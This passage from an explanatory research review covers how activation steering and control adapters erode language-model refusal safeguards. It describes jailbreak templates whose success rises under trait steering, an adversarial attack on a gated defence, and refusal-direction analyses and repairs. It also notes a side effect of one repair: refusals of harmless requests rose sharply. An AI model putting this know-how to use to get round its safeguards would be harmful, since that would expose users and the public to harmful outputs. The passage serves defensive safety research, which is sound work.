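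*CLEAR* reasonably calls the evaluation exploratory. It covers one model with 2.6 billion parameters, allows only small changes, and uses an attack the researchers built themselves. The attack's objective rewards a compliant opening but doesn't explicitly reward a low gate value, so an attack aimed at the whole defence might succeed more often. The comparison also lacks an undefended model, which would show how much protection the ungated methods had to begin with.

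The test also doesn't fit the threat models well, because API users cannot edit hidden states and anyone who can edit them can usually switch the adapter off. It is still useful as a stress test, because if a tiny displacement breaks a defence, some prompt may produce a similar displacement. *CLEAR* doesn't show whether such prompts exist.

### Steering that weakens safety

A defence can also weaken without any attack on its adapter if the developer steers the model for some other purpose. Li and colleagues tested this risk in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), using six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness by contrasting multiple-choice answers that show the trait with answers that don't. They then steered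 the models with these vectors while sending 100 harmful requests, either plainly or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates.

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report that the largest changes in attack success were an increase of 57% and a decrease of 50%. These are percentage points, because they are the steered rate minus the unsteered rate. For a safe model on which 4% of attacks succeed without steering, a relative increase of 57% would raise the rate to 6.3%, but an increase of 57 points would raise it to 61%.

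Results for plain harmful requests usually shifted by less than 15 points, while the templates often produced increases of more than 30. Larger Qwen models changed more than smaller ones, even though fewer attacks succeeded against them before steering. A trait's effect was hard to predict from its meaning. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful.

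A vector that reduces attack success can still be a poor defence. Li and colleagues found that steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced attack success but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Steering towards self-awareness increased attack success and reduced those refusals.

Vectors meant to reduce over-refusal carry a similar risk, and a developer might well want one after installing a defence that refuses too much. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for this purpose on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On the usual tests, the steered models answered more harmless questions, still refused plainly worded harmful ones and kept their general skills. But they were substantially more vulnerable than before steering when jailbreak text was placed in front of the harmful requests. This happened even with methods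 designed to preserve refusals, including one that makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for justified refusal.

The gain in helpfulness can be small compared with the risk. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector in *Steering Externalities* reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but made the model easier to jailbreak. That vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so some loss of safety was likely. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points on three models, but it also weakened safety. This is more surprising, because the researchers computed it by comparing prompts with and without a formatting instruction. The attackers in these tests saw only the replies and could not access the steering, so the developer's own change created the weakness.

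### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Adding a vector $u$ with multiplier $m$ moves the hidden state by $m\,\|u\|\cos(u,\hat r)$ along a refusal direction $\hat r$, so if the cosine is negative, steering towards the trait also steers away from refusal. For each model, they measured how fast attack success rose with the multiplier and fitted a straight line relating that rate to the cosine.

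On five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation under one of the templates. For Qwen2.5-32B, the fitted coefficient was −193. At a multiplier of 1.5, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to refusal would therefore raise attack success by about 29 points more than a vector at right angles to refusal. For Llama-2-7B, the difference would be 5.5 points. There was no such relation on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

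These correlations are strong, but judging by the published statistics, each line appears to be fitted to only about nine vectors. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Part of that trend may come from the vectors' length, since the formula contains $\|u\|$ but the regression uses only the cosine.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, they subtracted each vector's projection onto the refusal direction before steering. This shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap does not fully explain the damage. On Qwen2.5-14B under one template, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

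Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much of the effect remained. Refusal may depend on several directions, and they removed only one. Later layers may also convert the rest of the vector into a change that reduces refusal, even if it was perpendicular to the removed direction when it was added. The second reason would also limit any defence that checks steering vectors only at the layer where they are added.

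Li and Kasneci's repair, which learns the direction to remove, did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the success rate of the most effective combination of attack and trait from 4.7% to 51.2%. Removing the refusal direction left the worst case at 51.4%, while removing the learned direction reduced it to 8.3%. The repair also worked against three kinds of attack it was not trained on. The harmful component therefore seems largely separable from the useful one, but the refusal direction is a poor approximation of it.

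The limits on over-refusal and on changes to the intended effect proved essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in one experiment on Llama, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

### Effects that overlap doesn't explain

If overlap with a single direction caused the damage, reversing a vector should reverse its effect on safety. Li and Kasneci's results allow a simple check. Let $\Delta(\alpha)$ be the change in attack success at strength $\alpha$. It splits into a part that changes sign with the vector and a part that stays the same:

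$$\Delta_{\text{reversing}} = \frac{\Delta(1)-\Delta(-1)}{2}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{constant}} = \frac{\Delta(1)+\Delta(-1)}{2}.$$

The next table applies this to their results for a template that discourages refusals, in percentage points.

| Model | $\Delta(1)$ | $\Delta(-1)$ | Reversing part | Constant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +24.1 | −13.1 | 18.60 | 5.50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +21.4 | −7.3 | 14.35 | 7.05 |
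| Llama-3.1-8B | +26.5 | +6.8 | 9.85 | 16.65 |

Overlap could explain most of the effect on the Qwen models. On Llama, steering in either direction weakened safety. Llama's attack success rate was below 5% without steering, so it could not fall much, which makes the constant part of the effect look larger. But this cannot explain why reversing the vector raised the rate by 6.8 points.

The explanation fits Lowet and Kurzeja's control adapters even less well. These adapters were trained on documents with no values content, and in all six training runs they raised the prompt-revising attacker's success rate from 44% to between 97% and 100%.

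If overlap with the refusal direction were responsible, the gated versions should have had almost no effect, because their cosine similarities with it were within about 0.024 of zero. Any small effect should also have reversed with the sign, but both signs weakened the defence.

Lowet and Kurzeja blame a general shift away from the model's usual behaviour for the damage, which they connect to an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that even fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety. *Steering Externalities* cites a related finding by Korznikov and colleagues that steering along random directions was enough to break safeguards. On this account, refusal depends on hidden states staying close to those the model had during safety training, and a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt it.

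The near-zero cosines don't entirely rule out a role for the refusal direction. Each cosine measures how closely what the adapter adds at one layer aligns with the refusal direction at that layer, but the adapter acts at all 32 layers, and later layers transform what it adds. A better test would run harmful prompts with the control adapter on and off, then measure how far their hidden states move along the refusal direction in later layers. A large shift away from refusal would mean the adapter suppresses refusal indirectly. If the shift were small and the model still complied, the single refusal direction would be the wrong thing to monitor.
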